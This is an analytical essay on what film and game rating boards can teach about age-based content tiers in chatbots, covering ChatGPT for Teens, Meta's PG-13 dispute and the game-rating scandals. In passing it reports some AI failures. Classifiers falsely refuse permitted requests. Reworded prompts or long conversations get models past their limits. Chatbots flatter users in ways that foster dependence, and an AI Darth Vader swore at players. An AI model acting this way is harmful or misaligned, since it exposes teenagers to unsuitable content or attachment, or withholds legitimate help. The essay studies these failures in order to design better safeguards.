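# Lessons from age-rating boards for designing tiered content levels in generative AI

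## What do rating boards do, and what is a content tier in an AI system?

A rating board assigns age categories to films, games or apps. A board may belong to an industry, a state or both. Its categories, such as PG-13 or 18, appear on posters and game boxes and help parents, cinemas and shops judge works they have not seen. The American film system began in 1968, and the British board is more than fifty years older.

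Companies that run generative AI (software that writes text or makes pictures on request) now also sort content by age, using content tiers. A content tier is a setting that fixes what an AI system will produce for one group of users, such as teenagers or verified adults. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version of its chatbot, on 18 August 2026, and Meta applies a "13+" setting to teenagers' Instagram accounts. Boards and AI companies both have to draw a line between neighbouring age categories or tiers, and then put each piece of content on the right side of it. They do this very differently, as one film and one chatbot request will show.

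### One film through the American board

The Classification and Rating Administration (CARA) rates films for American cinemas. It is a division of the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the large studios' trade body, which founded it with the cinema owners' association, now Cinema United. American law does not require films to be rated. But according to CARA's *Resources & FAQS*, MPA members agree to submit every film they release in theatres, and many independent producers submit theirs too, because most theatres prefer rated films.

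CARA rates films in five categories. Anyone can see a G film, and PG suggests parental guidance. PG-13 is a stronger warning about children under 13. Children under 17 need a parent or guardian with them to see an R film, and no one aged 17 or under can see an NC-17 film. Cinemas enforce the ratings.

Wes Anderson's *Asteroid City* (2023) went through nearly every stage of the procedure. Its distributor, Focus Features, belongs to Universal, an MPA member, so it had to submit the film to CARA. CARA supports itself on submission fees, which rise with a film's production cost. CARA's *Submit a film* lists current fees from $3,150 for a film that cost under $500,000 to $27,000 for one that cost over $75 million, with lower rates for small distributors that were not involved in the production.

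The Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020) require each film rater to have a child between five and fifteen on joining and no other affiliation with the entertainment industry. Raters serve for up to seven years. CARA keeps the names of ordinary raters secret to protect them from pressure, but the names of the chair and senior raters are public. The MPA's chairman appoints the chair with the agreement of the cinema owners' president, and the chair picks the raters, aiming to reflect the diversity of American parents. Raters estimate the rating that most American parents would give, rather than judging what children ought to see. CARA runs national surveys of parents to keep that estimate current.

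At least five raters must watch each film, and CARA tries for an odd number to avoid ties, NBC Los Angeles reported from an interview with the chair, Kelly McMahon. The panel watches about three films a day, each through the end of the credits. Each rater fills in a preliminary ballot before any discussion. A senior rater then leads a discussion, a simple majority decides the category, and each rater completes a final ballot listing the content they think requires it. The distributor gets the result by email within 24 hours of the screening.

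Parts of the written standard are almost mechanical. A single use of one of the harsher sexual swear words as an expletive requires at least a PG-13. A second use, or a single use in a sexual sense, requires an R unless two-thirds of the raters vote that most parents would accept a PG-13. Any drug use also requires at least a PG-13. The rules on violence and nudity leave much more to the raters' judgment. Violence in a PG-13 film should generally not be "both realistic and extreme or persistent", and nudity "generally will not be sexually oriented".

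CARA's raters gave *Asteroid City* an R for "brief graphic nudity", a stricter rating than its distributor wanted. That phrase is the film's content descriptor, a short label for the kind of content a work contains, such as violence or gambling, separate from its age category. CARA's descriptors cover only the content strong enough to have earned the category. An R film with a descriptor for sexual content alone may also contain plenty of violence, as long as the violence stays at the PG-13 level or below.

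A distributor who dislikes a rating can edit the film and resubmit it without a further fee, and the senior rater will advise on how to get the rating the distributor wants. Companies outside the MPA can also release the film unrated. The distributor can instead appeal, as Focus did, for a tenth of the original fee, with a minimum of $250.

The Appeals Board, rather than a group of parents, hears the appeal. Its members come mainly from the studios, the cinema chains and some independent companies, though up to four bodies from outside the business may also hold seats. The members watch the film, then each side speaks for up to fifteen minutes and replies for up to ten. Neither side may mention how the rating would affect the film's earnings or how another country rated it. They may cite other films with similar content, but the members then hear a formal caution that such comparisons can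 mislead, partly because parents' values may have changed since. The board votes in secret and overturns a rating only if two-thirds of those voting find it "clearly erroneous".

Anderson and Kiska Higgs, Focus's president of production, argued the appeal on 19 April 2023 and won. CARA (2023) announced the new rating as PG-13 for "brief graphic nudity, smoking, and some suggestive material". The descriptor kept the same wording for the nudity and added the smoking and suggestive material, which were too mild to count towards an R but strong enough to count towards a PG-13. CARA reviews some 500 to 600 films a year and usually sees fewer than five appeals. A tied vote leaves the rating unchanged, so when the Appeals Board tied over the horror film *Infinity Pool* in October 2022, its NC-17 stood, as CARA (2022) reported.

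A CARA rating applies to one version of one film. Every copy of that version shown or sold in the United States must be identical to the one the raters saw. If a distributor wants to release a different cut with a different rating after the film has opened in cinemas, it must withdraw the first version from theatres and normally wait ninety days, so that the public does not confuse the two.

### How other boards differ

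Australia's Classification Board also rated *Asteroid City*, giving it an M, for mature audiences, with the advice "Brief nudity". It also graded the impact of six elements on a scale from none to high. Themes, violence, language and sex were rated mild, drug use was rated none, and only nudity reached the M level. A parent can therefore see how strong the milder elements were, which CARA's descriptor leaves out.

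The table compares that board with three others: the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC); the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), the American games industry's own body, founded in 1994; and Pan European Game Information (PEGI), which has rated games for most of Europe since 2003.

| Board | Legal force | Funding | Categories | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBFC (UK; film and video) | Discs need a category by law; local councils license cinemas and normally follow the BBFC; streaming is voluntary | Fees from companies that submit works | U, PG, 12A (cinema) or 12 (video), 15, 18, R18 | Staff view the work and apply published guidelines, which the board revises after consulting the public |
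| ESRB (US; games) | Voluntary, but console makers and large shops insist on a rating | Fees from publishers | E, E10+, T, M, AO | Boxed games: publisher's questionnaire and a video of the strongest content, seen by trained raters. Most downloads: questionnaire alone |
| PEGI (Europe; games) | Industry code; some countries back it with law, as the UK does for boxed games rated 12 and over | Fees from publishers | 3, 7, 12, 16, 18 | Publisher's questionnaire yields a provisional category; outside examiners check it |
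| Classification Board (Australia; film and games) | Statute: most works need a classification before sale or public screening | Application fees and public money | G, PG, M, MA15+, R18+, X18+ (films only), RC (refused) | Government-appointed members grade the impact of six elements; approved tools and accredited classifiers handle part of the volume |

Games explain much of the variety in the last column. A rater can watch a film in two hours, but a game may last a hundred hours and go differently for each player, so the game boards start from what the publisher declares. According to an older guide, Kotaku's *How game and movie ratings work*, the ESRB uses three specially trained raters who are anonymous, like CARA's, have no ties to the games industry, and need not be expert players. Where the questionnaire determines the rating without a rater, the producer is in effect rating its own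 product, which is called self-rating.

Two common complaints against the boards are ratings creep and capture. Ratings creep is a gradual increase in the violence, sex or strong language allowed in the same age category. Capture occurs when a rater comes to serve the firms it rates instead of the public.

### How an AI tier works

A chatbot writes each reply on request, so a panel has no finished work to review in advance. If a fifteen-year-old asks one to play her boyfriend in a story, the reply has to appear within seconds. The company therefore has to decide beforehand how the system should treat requests of this kind, and build that decision into several parts of the product.

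A content tier starts with a written policy. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for users aged 13 to 17, after the American Psychological Association had reviewed an early draft. The four top-level commitments are broad. They include putting teen safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, and treating teenagers "like teens", without condescending to them or assuming they are adults. The working rules are narrower. As Fox News summarised them, the models must avoid immersive romantic roleplay, first-person intimacy, and violent or sexual roleplay with teenagers, even when nothing graphic occurs. These rules cover the boyfriend story. A film in which two teenagers fall in love can easily be rated PG, so the policy concerns something other than how explicit the words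 are.

In August 2026 OpenAI tightened the policy again. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. OpenAI says all of this describes intended behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the preamble to the Model Spec sets out the company's own goals and is not a direct instruction to the model.

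Training turns the policy into habits. A language model gets its general abilities from a very large body of text, and the company then trains it further towards the behaviour it wants. The company may show the model examples of good answers to imitate. It may also have the model write several answers to the same request, score each against the policy, and adjust the model so that answers like the better ones become more likely. Neither method guarantees the behaviour. A trained model will usually decline to play the boyfriend, but it may agree if the request is reworded or comes forty messages into an innocent story.

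A model that serves both adults and teenagers also needs information about which group the user belongs to. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* help page, for example, describes the product as "the same capable ChatGPT" with extra tools and settings. A company can identify teenage users to the model through a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation and hidden from the user. The prompt might state that the user is under 18 and list the subjects that need care. It is the easiest part of a tier to change, because a new sentence can take effect the same day without retraining the model.

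A classifier is a program, separate from the model, that scores a text, image or request for a kind of content, so that the company can block anything above a chosen score. One classifier may score the girl's request before it reaches the model, and another may score the model's reply before it reaches her. Either can cause a miss, in which a tier lets through content above its line, or a false refusal, in which the tier blocks content below that line.

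The cut-off score determines how many misses and false refusals the company gets. In an invented example, a classifier scores 1,000 requests between 0 and 1, and 50 of them are truly above the line. With the cut-off at 0.8, it blocks 35 of the 50 and mistakenly blocks 5 of the other 950, which makes 15 misses and 5 false refusals. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 might block 46 of the 50 but also 40 harmless requests, which makes 4 misses and 40 false refusals. Moving the cut-off can never reduce both kinds of error at once, so reducing both requires a better classifier.

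Choosing the cut-off is one form of calibration, which means adjusting a rater or a classifier so that its decisions match the written standard. CARA calibrates people, with a training curriculum for new raters and periodic reviews for the rest. The natural tool for calibrating a program is a reference set, a fixed collection of examples with agreed ratings for repeatedly testing raters or models.

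Google and Microsoft let outside developers who build products on their models adjust the cut-off. According to Google's 2025 documentation, developers using its Gemini models could set separate thresholds for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. The settings for each category ranged from blocking anything with even a low probability of being unsafe to blocking nothing. Developers could not turn off some protections, such as those for child safety. Microsoft's 2025 documentation for its Azure service also listed four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm). By default, its filter blocked medium- and high-severity content in both requests and replies.

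The two scales look alike but measure different things. Google's default method graded how likely a text was to be harmful, so a mild but unmistakable insult could score above an ambiguous passage about something much worse. Microsoft's method graded how bad the content was, which is closer to how the Australian board grades impact.

### The age gate

None of these parts can help if the system mistakes the fifteen-year-old for an adult. An age gate determines which tier a user gets, based on stated age, estimated age or proof of age. In a cinema, the age gate is the person who checks tickets. ChatGPT uses all three kinds of evidence, and one kind can override another.

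A user who gives an age between 13 and 17 goes straight into the teen tier. A user who gives an adult's date of birth may also end up there, because OpenAI separately estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals that include the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use the service, and the age of the account. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* also lists the user's stated age. The estimate can change, so an account may move from the adult tier to the teen tier after months of use. In December 2025, early in the rollout, OpenAI said it would default to the under-18 experience whenever it was not confident of someone's age or had incomplete information, so adults whose age is in doubt would get the teen version.

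An adult who is placed in the teen tier by mistake can leave it by proving their age to Persona, an outside verification company. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but never sees the document. Once Persona has verified someone, OpenAI stops estimating that person's age.

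### The tiers on offer

In ChatGPT for Teens, the model takes extra care with graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and content that promotes extreme dieting or body shaming. Much of the rest of the product has little to do with content as rating boards understand it. It has a study mode that leads pupils through a problem step by step, reminds users to take breaks, lets parents shut the service off during certain hours, and carries no advertisements. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, a side-by-side list of adult and teen settings, adds that the company's Atlas browser turns on safe search by default for teenagers to hide explicit links.

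The tier also combines several safeguards, and one of them can be turned off separately. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes a switch, called "Reduce sensitive content", that is on by default for teenagers and that they cannot turn off. A parent with a linked account may be able to turn it off, which leaves the other teen protections in place and puts the teenager between the two tiers. Adults can turn the same switch on for themselves. When the system identifies an account holder as 18 or older, the switch turns off automatically and the link to the parent's account ends.

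Meta announced its setting in October 2025 and applies it to Instagram's Teen Accounts by default. The company reviewed its content policies for teenagers against film-rating criteria for ages 13 and up and against feedback from parents, according to its statement in the Motion Picture Association's *Meta Agrees to MPA’s Limits on “PG-13” References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026). The title refers to a dispute over the name. The setting mostly governs other people's posts, but Meta's original announcement extended it to the company's AI chatbots, which were not to give teenagers answers that would feel out of place in a film for that age. Parents could choose a stricter setting, Limited Content.

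Elon Musk's company xAI marketed its chatbot, Grok, as permissive. From August 2025, Grok's image and video generator let users pick a content tier from a menu, which included the tamer "Normal" and "Fun" modes and a "Spicy" mode that allowed partial nudity. Grok drew worldwide condemnation that year after people used it to fabricate sexual images of real people, including children (AFP, *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*, 2026).

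That AFP report is mainly about a tier that does not exist, an adult mode for ChatGPT. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. The company delayed the feature twice and put it on hold indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Some employees had doubted that the product fitted OpenAI's mission, and investors thought the risk to its reputation was large relative to the likely revenue. OpenAI said that it first wanted long-term research into the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment. On 6 September 2026 the adult mode still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and users who asked for erotic content still ran into the existing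 restrictions. Adults who proved their age at that point could move from the teen tier to the ordinary one, which was the highest available.

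## Can a rating made for finished works fit a system that writes on request?

Meta originally presented its 13+ setting for teenagers under the PG-13 name. The headline of its 14 October 2025 announcement described Instagram's Teen Accounts as "Guided by PG-13 Ratings", according to Gizmodo. Broadband Breakfast's *Instagram Says It's Limiting Teens to PG-13 Content* reports that the standard also covered Meta's chatbots. The film industry objected at once. Much of its case concerned a trademark, but the dispute also raised the question, for every AI company with a teen tier, of whether a standard for judging finished films can describe a system that writes something new for each user.

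### The PG-13 dispute

Charles Rivkin, chairman of the Motion Picture Association (MPA), replied the same day in *MPA Statement on Instagram Using the PG-13 Rating* (2025). He said that Meta had not contacted the association beforehand and that any claim of a connection to film ratings was inaccurate. On 28 October the association sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter. Ortutay (2025) reported in *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of ‘PG-13 ratings’* that the letter covered Meta's "AI tools" as well as Teen Accounts.

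The association mainly argued that its raters judge a whole film in context, whereas Meta appeared to rely heavily on automated tools, so Meta's settings "literally cannot be" guided by PG-13, according to the passages printed in TheWrap's *MPA Sends Meta Cease-and-Desist Letter Over Using 'PG-13'*. The association also feared for its reputation, because parents annoyed by Meta's mistakes might blame the film ratings. *How Instagram's 'PG-13' branding for teens unraveled* (Jacobs and Holtermann, 2026) says the association cited a 2025 report whose researchers had found sexual content, self-harm material and graphic injuries while testing Teen Accounts. Meta said the report misrepresented its work.

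Meta answered that it had never claimed the association's raters would assess Instagram. It said it had used a term parents already knew to explain its own policy, and called this "nominative fair use", the trademark doctrine that lets one company use another's mark to refer to the other's product. Ipsos surveyed 1,000 American parents for Meta, and 90% said the change would make it easier to understand what their teenager was likely to see. Public Knowledge's *Instagram's Borrowed Credibility* pointed out that the parents were responding to a description of a system that had not yet launched. The survey is good evidence that the name reassures parents, but it does not show whether the name is accurate.

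Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025) reports that parents around the world had given the company more than 3 million ratings of Instagram content. In September 2025, Meta asked American and British parents to review posts it had recommended to teenagers, and most parents objected to fewer than 2% of them. CARA also tries to match the view of most parents, so Meta's method here was closer to CARA's than the letter acknowledged. However, the exercise covered Instagram posts, and Meta gave no such figure for its chatbots' replies.

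The film criteria had already proved awkward to apply to Instagram. The one-swear-word rule for PG-13 assumes a film of around two hours, but an Instagram clip may last a few seconds, so Meta's staff had to decide whether every clip should get its own swear word. They decided to leave clips with a swear word visible but not recommend them to teenagers, Liz Arcamona, Instagram's product policy director, told Jacobs and Holtermann. Instagram also stopped recommending amateur stunts that a teenager might copy, because parents worry more about these than about Tom Cruise riding a motorcycle off a cliff in a PG-13 film. On near-nudity and suggestive poses, Instagram was already stricter than PG-13.

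On 19 December 2025, Meta changed "guided by PG-13" to "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+". Meta and the Motion Picture Association met with a mediator in February 2026, and the association announced a settlement on 31 March, effective 15 April. Meta agreed to "substantially reduce" its references to PG-13 and to publish a disclaimer stating that it did not work with the association, that the association neither rates nor endorses anything on Instagram, and that Meta's moderation systems "are not the same as a movie ratings board".

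The policies stayed the same. In Meta's *Instagram Expands Teen Accounts Inspired by 13+ Content Ratings* (2026), which took the setting to more countries, the company still measured its AIs' replies against films for ages 13 and up. No court ruled on the dispute, so the settlement limits only what Meta may call its setting. Techdirt's *Meta Caves To The MPAA Over Instagram’s Use Of ‘PG-13’* called the quarrel silly because film ratings are inconsistent. It said both sides had missed the real objection, which is that nobody can review hundreds of millions of short posts from people in very different cultures the way a panel watches a 90-minute film.

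### What a film has and a chatbot lacks

Unlike an Instagram post, a chatbot's reply does not exist until a teenager asks for it, so it is even less like a film than the posts in the dispute are.

CARA rates only completed films, and it may keep a copy so it can later check what cinemas are showing. Under the Motion Picture Association's rules, the chair may read a script in advance and advise the producer, but the raters disregard that advice when they rate the film. A company's written policy for a chatbot is much like the script, in that it records what the makers intend and someone still has to look at what they made.

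A chatbot keeps producing new content, so nobody can review all of it. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) describes the problem this creates for existing law. More than twenty American states require age checks on pornographic sites, usually when at least a third of a site's content is pornographic. A chatbot has no fixed body of content, so that share can't be calculated. The rule allowing one swear word per film fails in the same way, because the limit could become one per reply, one per conversation or one per month.

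A rater can at most state how often a chatbot's replies exceed the limit for their tier. Suppose one in every 100,000 replies in a teen tier exceeds the limit, and teenagers receive 20 million replies a day. They would then receive 200 replies above the limit each day, even though most people would call the tier very reliable. The measured rate also depends on which requests the tester tries, so testers have to justify their choice of requests.

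A user's requests shape what a generative system produces. In older games, the player picked a line from a menu, and the character gave a reply a writer had prepared. *AI Companion Legislation in the United States* (2026) explains that such characters could not respond to anything unexpected. In May 2025 Epic Games put an AI version of Darth Vader, built with Google's Gemini model, into its online game Fortnite. When a player swore at Vader, he swore back, and in another clip he appeared to use an anti-gay slur, according to Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*. No writer had scripted those words, so a rater who played politely might never have heard them.

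Conversations and films both build up context, but raters watch the whole film before rating it. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) tested child safety by having one language model play a child and ask other models a series of follow-up questions. Answers often got worse over many turns, even from models that had handled single questions well. Telling the models the child's age improved their answers overall but did not significantly slow the decline (p = 0.127, meaning that a difference of that size could easily arise by chance). The child was simulated, and the model playing it sometimes refused to ask childlike questions in the sensitive scenarios, so the effect on real children could be larger or smaller.

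OpenAI has described the same weakness in ChatGPT, which might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, then give an answer that breaks its safeguards after many more messages. According to The Decoder, the company later reported reliability above 95% in long, difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further changes meant to catch risk that emerges over time. These reports suggest that companies can reduce the problem, but a rater who scores replies one at a time will miss part of it.

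A chatbot can also change while its name stays the same. CARA treats a new cut of a film as a new work that needs its own rating, but OpenAI can replace the model behind ChatGPT without launching a new product. The Decoder reported that in the mental-health conversations OpenAI tested in 2025, GPT-5 gave 39 to 52% fewer problematic answers than the older GPT-4o. A certificate based on GPT-4o would therefore have misdescribed GPT-5, and another update could make the answers worse. Quick updates can also fix problems. Epic said it had fixed Vader's swearing within 30 minutes, according to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*. A ninety-day wait like the one film distributors face would have delayed that fix.

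A rating made for finished works is least suited to harms that no single passage contains. Mosseri and Wang (2025), the head of Instagram and Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that parents' worries about technology fall into three groups: who their teenagers are interacting with, what content they see, and whether their time is well spent. A film rating addresses only the second.

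The sentence "I'm so interested in what you have to say!" would be acceptable in a G-rated film. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, cites it as an example of language that encourages people to treat a chatbot as a person and become attached to it. The paper attributes chatbots' tendency to please people to how companies train them. A lonely fifteen-year-old who hears such things every night for months may come to depend on the chatbot, even though a rater could find nothing objectionable in any line of the log. OpenAI now treats emotional reliance on AI as a separate safety problem, alongside psychosis and self-harm.

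Companies have mostly dealt with this by restricting access. Meta first limited teenagers to AI characters that discuss subjects such as education, sports and hobbies. In January 2026 it said it would suspend their access to all AI characters until a new version was ready. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would ban under-18s from chatting with its invented characters. Fortune (2025), reporting on that ban, also mentioned internal Meta guidelines, obtained by Reuters, that had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the examples were inaccurate and that it had removed them.

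### What the game boards learned

Game boards have dealt with interactive works since the 1990s, and two of their worst embarrassments came from content that their raters never saw.

Take-Two's subsidiary Rockstar Games submitted *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* to the ESRB in September 2004. The board rated it M, for players 17 and over, with descriptors that included Strong Sexual Content. Rockstar did not tell the board that the disc also held an interactive sex scene it had disabled, and files that could make female characters appear nude. On 9 June 2005, two days after the PC version came out, enthusiasts posted a program called Hot Coffee that unlocked the scene. Console players later reached it with extra hardware and cheat codes.

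The ESRB (2005) revoked the M rating on 20 July. Its investigators had found the explicit material "in a fully rendered, unmodified form" on the discs for all three platforms. Shops could put Adults Only stickers on their stock or exchange it for a version without the scene, and most chose not to sell the stickered game. Returns cost Take-Two $24.5 million. Take-Two (2005) blamed the new rating on an "unauthorized third party" modification.

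Take-Two had a point. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, acknowledged in its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2006) that the ESRB's published rules at the time did not tell publishers to disclose content that players could reach only by altering the code. The FTC still charged the companies with deceiving buyers, because they had advertised an M rating for a disc with unrated content that could, and did, change that rating.

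The companies settled without paying a fine. They had to disclose on boxes and in advertisements any content relevant to a rating, unless they had already disclosed it to the board, and to run a system for reviewing everything in a game before submission. The order was to last twenty years, with penalties of up to $11,000 for each violation. The Washington Times (2006) reported that lawmakers complained the agency had taken nearly a year to do so little.

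The ESRB meanwhile closed the gap in its rules by requiring publishers to disclose any pertinent content on the finished disc or remove it, even if players were never meant to reach it. In 2006 it raised the maximum fine to $1 million for publishers that failed to disclose such content.

Disclosure can also miss content that appears in ordinary play, as it did with *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion*, a fantasy game from Bethesda Softworks. On 3 May 2006 the ESRB (2006) moved the game from T, for players of 13 and over, to M because its blood and gore were more detailed than the raters had originally considered, and because the PC disc held a locked art file that a player's modification could use to show topless women. Players could not reach that file on the Xbox 360, but the board raised that version to M too, so the gore must have been enough by itself. The board had confirmed the undisclosed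 content by playing and monitoring the game after release.

Bethesda accepted the new rating but disputed the reasoning. It had sent the ESRB a 60-page account of the game's explicit content, according to Engadget's *Bethesda responds to Oblivion rating change* (2006), and it insisted that the game had no nudity without a third-party modification. The British board, the BBFC, agreed on that point and kept its 15 rating. A BBFC spokesperson said in GamesIndustry.biz's *Oblivion mod prompts ESRB ratings change* that a recall might have been necessary if the developer itself had included such content and failed to disclose it.

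Both boards tried to separate what a publisher ships from what players make. In its advice to parents about *Oblivion*, the ESRB (2006) said that no rating service could account for modifications created by players. This division is hard to apply to a language model. A reworded request that gets a chatbot to write something forbidden is rather like Hot Coffee, except that the user needs no extra software. But Rockstar's scene was on the disc, where an investigator could find it and a programmer could delete it. A model can write such a scene without containing a finished one, and its maker cannot list everything it might write. A company could still disclose which kinds of forbidden content its testers obtained, and how often. The FTC's demand for a proper review system would apply with little change, because it concerns the company's work before release.

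Older game boxes carried the ESRB notice "Game Experience May Change During Online Play", which the ESRB explained was a warning that it had not rated content created by players. The later wording is "Online interactions not rated by the ESRB", according to The Savvy Gamer's *The Truth About Game Ratings and What They Don't Tell You*. CARA similarly requires the packaging of film discs with bonus scenes to mention the "additional unrated material".

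Such notices are reasonable when the rated part is most of what people buy. For a chatbot, the interaction is the entire product, so the notice would leave nothing rated. The notice is also based on the idea that strangers wrote the offending words. When Darth Vader swore in Fortnite, the words came from a system that Epic had installed and could correct within half an hour. Epic's position was much closer to Rockstar's than to that of a company whose customers are rude to each other.

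### Which parts of a rating carry over

Public Knowledge complained that Instagram had borrowed the film board's name without its public criteria, stated reasons, appeals or independence. Public Knowledge gives the film board too much credit. It says that filmmakers appeal "frequently", but appeals are rare, and film companies dominate the board that hears them. Still, public criteria, stated reasons and appeals can all work without a finished film.

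Public criteria are the easiest part of age ratings to apply to generative AI. A company can publish what each tier should allow and refuse, with examples of each. OpenAI's Model Spec already does part of this by describing how the company intends its models to behave.

A film's content descriptor reports what is in the film, but a chatbot's would have to state what its tier may produce. The ESRB already has similar labels, including "Users Interact", which warns of possible exposure to other people's unfiltered content, and one for unrestricted internet access. A chatbot could carry a label for romantic roleplay or for a character that remembers past conversations, which would give parents some warning about the relationship with the chatbot as well as what it says. The ESRB's interactive labels don't affect its age categories, but other boards have chosen differently. Brazil has criteria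 for interactive features. Carcasole reports in *The ESRB Won’t Follow PEGI in New Ratings Rules Over Loot Boxes* that PEGI has announced an automatic 16 rating for games that sell random items for money.

Users would have to be able to appeal for stricter treatment as well as looser. A film company can ask CARA's Appeals Board only for the next less restrictive rating. Meta has tested letting parents who use its supervision tools flag posts they think teenagers should not see and later learn the outcome. A teen tier needs both kinds of appeal, because a parent may find a reply that the tier should have blocked, and a pupil writing an essay on a war poem may be wrongly refused help. Since the chatbot may never write the same reply again, each decision should cover that kind of request, and the company should add the request to the reference set so that it tests the next model on it too.

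A rater of generative AI would have to give up viewing the whole work and issuing a permanent certificate. It would instead need to test the system repeatedly, including in long conversations with users who push against its limits, and issue a result that names the version tested and lapses when the company changes the model or its instructions in any important way. Companies should be free to tighten a tier at once and test afterwards, or the rule would delay repairs like Epic's. Some people have proposed a film-style rating body for AI to do this work. Tech Policy Press describes a regulator's version, in which companies test their models, publish reports and show how they reduce foreseeable harms, but it concedes that the idea is underspecified and may be hard to enforce.

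A tester can find a swear word in an afternoon, but finding out whether teenagers are becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot means following the same teenagers for months.

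## Who decides where the lines go, and how is a model set to match them?

CARA, the American film ratings board, decides where to draw its lines by estimating what most parents think. The BBFC, its British counterpart, asks the public every few years. OpenAI wrote its rules for teenagers with advice from outside experts. Each method can justify some lines and not others. Parents can say which replies they would object to, for instance, but most have no way of knowing whether a chatbot's affection makes a lonely teenager lonelier.

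### Parents and the public

CARA's raters try only to predict what rating most parents would give a film. If they predict correctly, a typical parent who sees PG-13 on a poster learns roughly what she wanted to know. The board does not have to show that an R film would harm a twelve-year-old, and an R rating is not evidence that it would.

A majority standard also hides the size of the minority. If 55% of parents would accept a scene at PG-13, the film gets the same rating as one that 95% would accept. The other 45% can still keep their children at home. But a teenager usually uses a chatbot alone, so parents who disagree with the majority need a stricter setting they can switch on, like Meta's Limited Content. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that opposes most of the proposed limits on chatbots, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t)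 Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that such controls suit the differences between families better than one rule for everyone.

An estimate of parents' views is useful only for content that parents have views about. Most have heard swearing in films, but few have read months of a child's conversations with a chatbot. Parents' wishes can also conflict with a teenager's interests, most obviously when the teenager wants to ask about something they cannot discuss at home.

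The BBFC asks the public where the lines should go. It consulted 12,000 people across the UK throughout 2023, its largest consultation so far, and announced the resulting guidelines in March 2024, according to its *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences*. The previous round involved more than 10,000 people, according to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, *British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) publishes new Classification Guidelines*.

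The research agency We Are Family ran the latest round of research for the BBFC. It used an online survey, focus groups, film screenings, and parties where teenagers watched films with their friends. A separate online community gave people a safer setting to discuss sexual violence. Surveys reached more than 11,000 of the participants, according to the Market Research Society, so the detailed discussions probably involved far fewer people. Participants were shown 33 feature films and about 180 trailers and clips. In an article for the Good Governance Institute's *Changing with the times*, the BBFC said its guidelines also draw on expert advice and its own experience of classifying films.

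The new guidelines took effect on 1 May 2024. The table lists their main changes.

| Content | What participants told the BBFC | What the BBFC changed |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | More concern than before, in every age category | Intense or impactful scenes may need a higher category |
| Sex scenes | Too long and too detailed at 12A/12 | Similar scenes are more likely to get a 15 |
| Sex references | Acceptance at the border of 15 and 18, especially in comedy | More lenient treatment |
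| Cannabis | Slightly more acceptance at 12A/12 | Less restrictive, if the misuse is not detailed, glamorised or frequent |
| Solvent misuse | The old policy was too cautious | Less restrictive |
| Sexual or misogynistic insults | Parents worried that children would repeat them | May need a higher category |
| Trailers | Comfort with looser standards in most areas | May allow isolated strong language at 12A/12 |

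Sexual violence remained the public's greatest concern. Suicide and self-harm had risen to second place since 2019, and the BBFC said it would keep highlighting them in its content advice.

People wanted sex scenes treated more strictly at one rating boundary and sexual jokes treated more leniently at another. A general question about whether teenagers should see "sexual content" would not have revealed this difference. An AI company could use the same method by showing parents and teenagers conversations from either side of a proposed line. Some conversations would have to be long, because short excerpts would not show how a relationship with a chatbot develops.

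Consultation gives a line public backing. In the BBFC's research, 90% of parents and caregivers and 88% of teenagers aged 16 to 19 said they trusted its ratings all or most of the time. But the board commissioned this research itself, and trust in a rating does not show that it prevents harm. Question wording can also influence the answers. Desperate Living's *The BBFC Doesn’t Know What It Is Doing* (2024), a hostile blog post, complained that the board had issued a press release without the full consultation report, so readers could not look for leading questions. This complaint is fair, and the BBFC had published a full report on the previous round (BBFC, 2019). An AI company that cites a survey of parents should publish the questions and the examples it showed them.

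The BBFC expected its findings to guide decisions for four to five years. Chatbot rules need updating more often. OpenAI, for example, published its rules for teenagers in December 2025 and tightened them eight months later.

### Experts and OpenAI's rules for teenagers

OpenAI calls these rules the Under-18 Principles. They commit ChatGPT to putting safety first, treating teenagers like teenagers, encouraging offline relationships and trusted sources of help, and setting clear expectations. OpenAI said the areas that need extra care include self-harm, drugs and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. In these areas the model should offer safer alternatives and point the teenager towards offline support. If the danger is imminent, it should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

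OpenAI says developmental science informed the principles. The only outside reviewer it named was the American Psychological Association, whose chief executive, Arthur Evans, encouraged developers to take precautions suited to young people's development, with more protection for younger users. He also said that young people might benefit from AI if they balance it with human contact. His statement supports having a teen tier, but OpenAI still had to decide for itself questions such as whether ChatGPT may help a sixteen-year-old write a love poem to his girlfriend.

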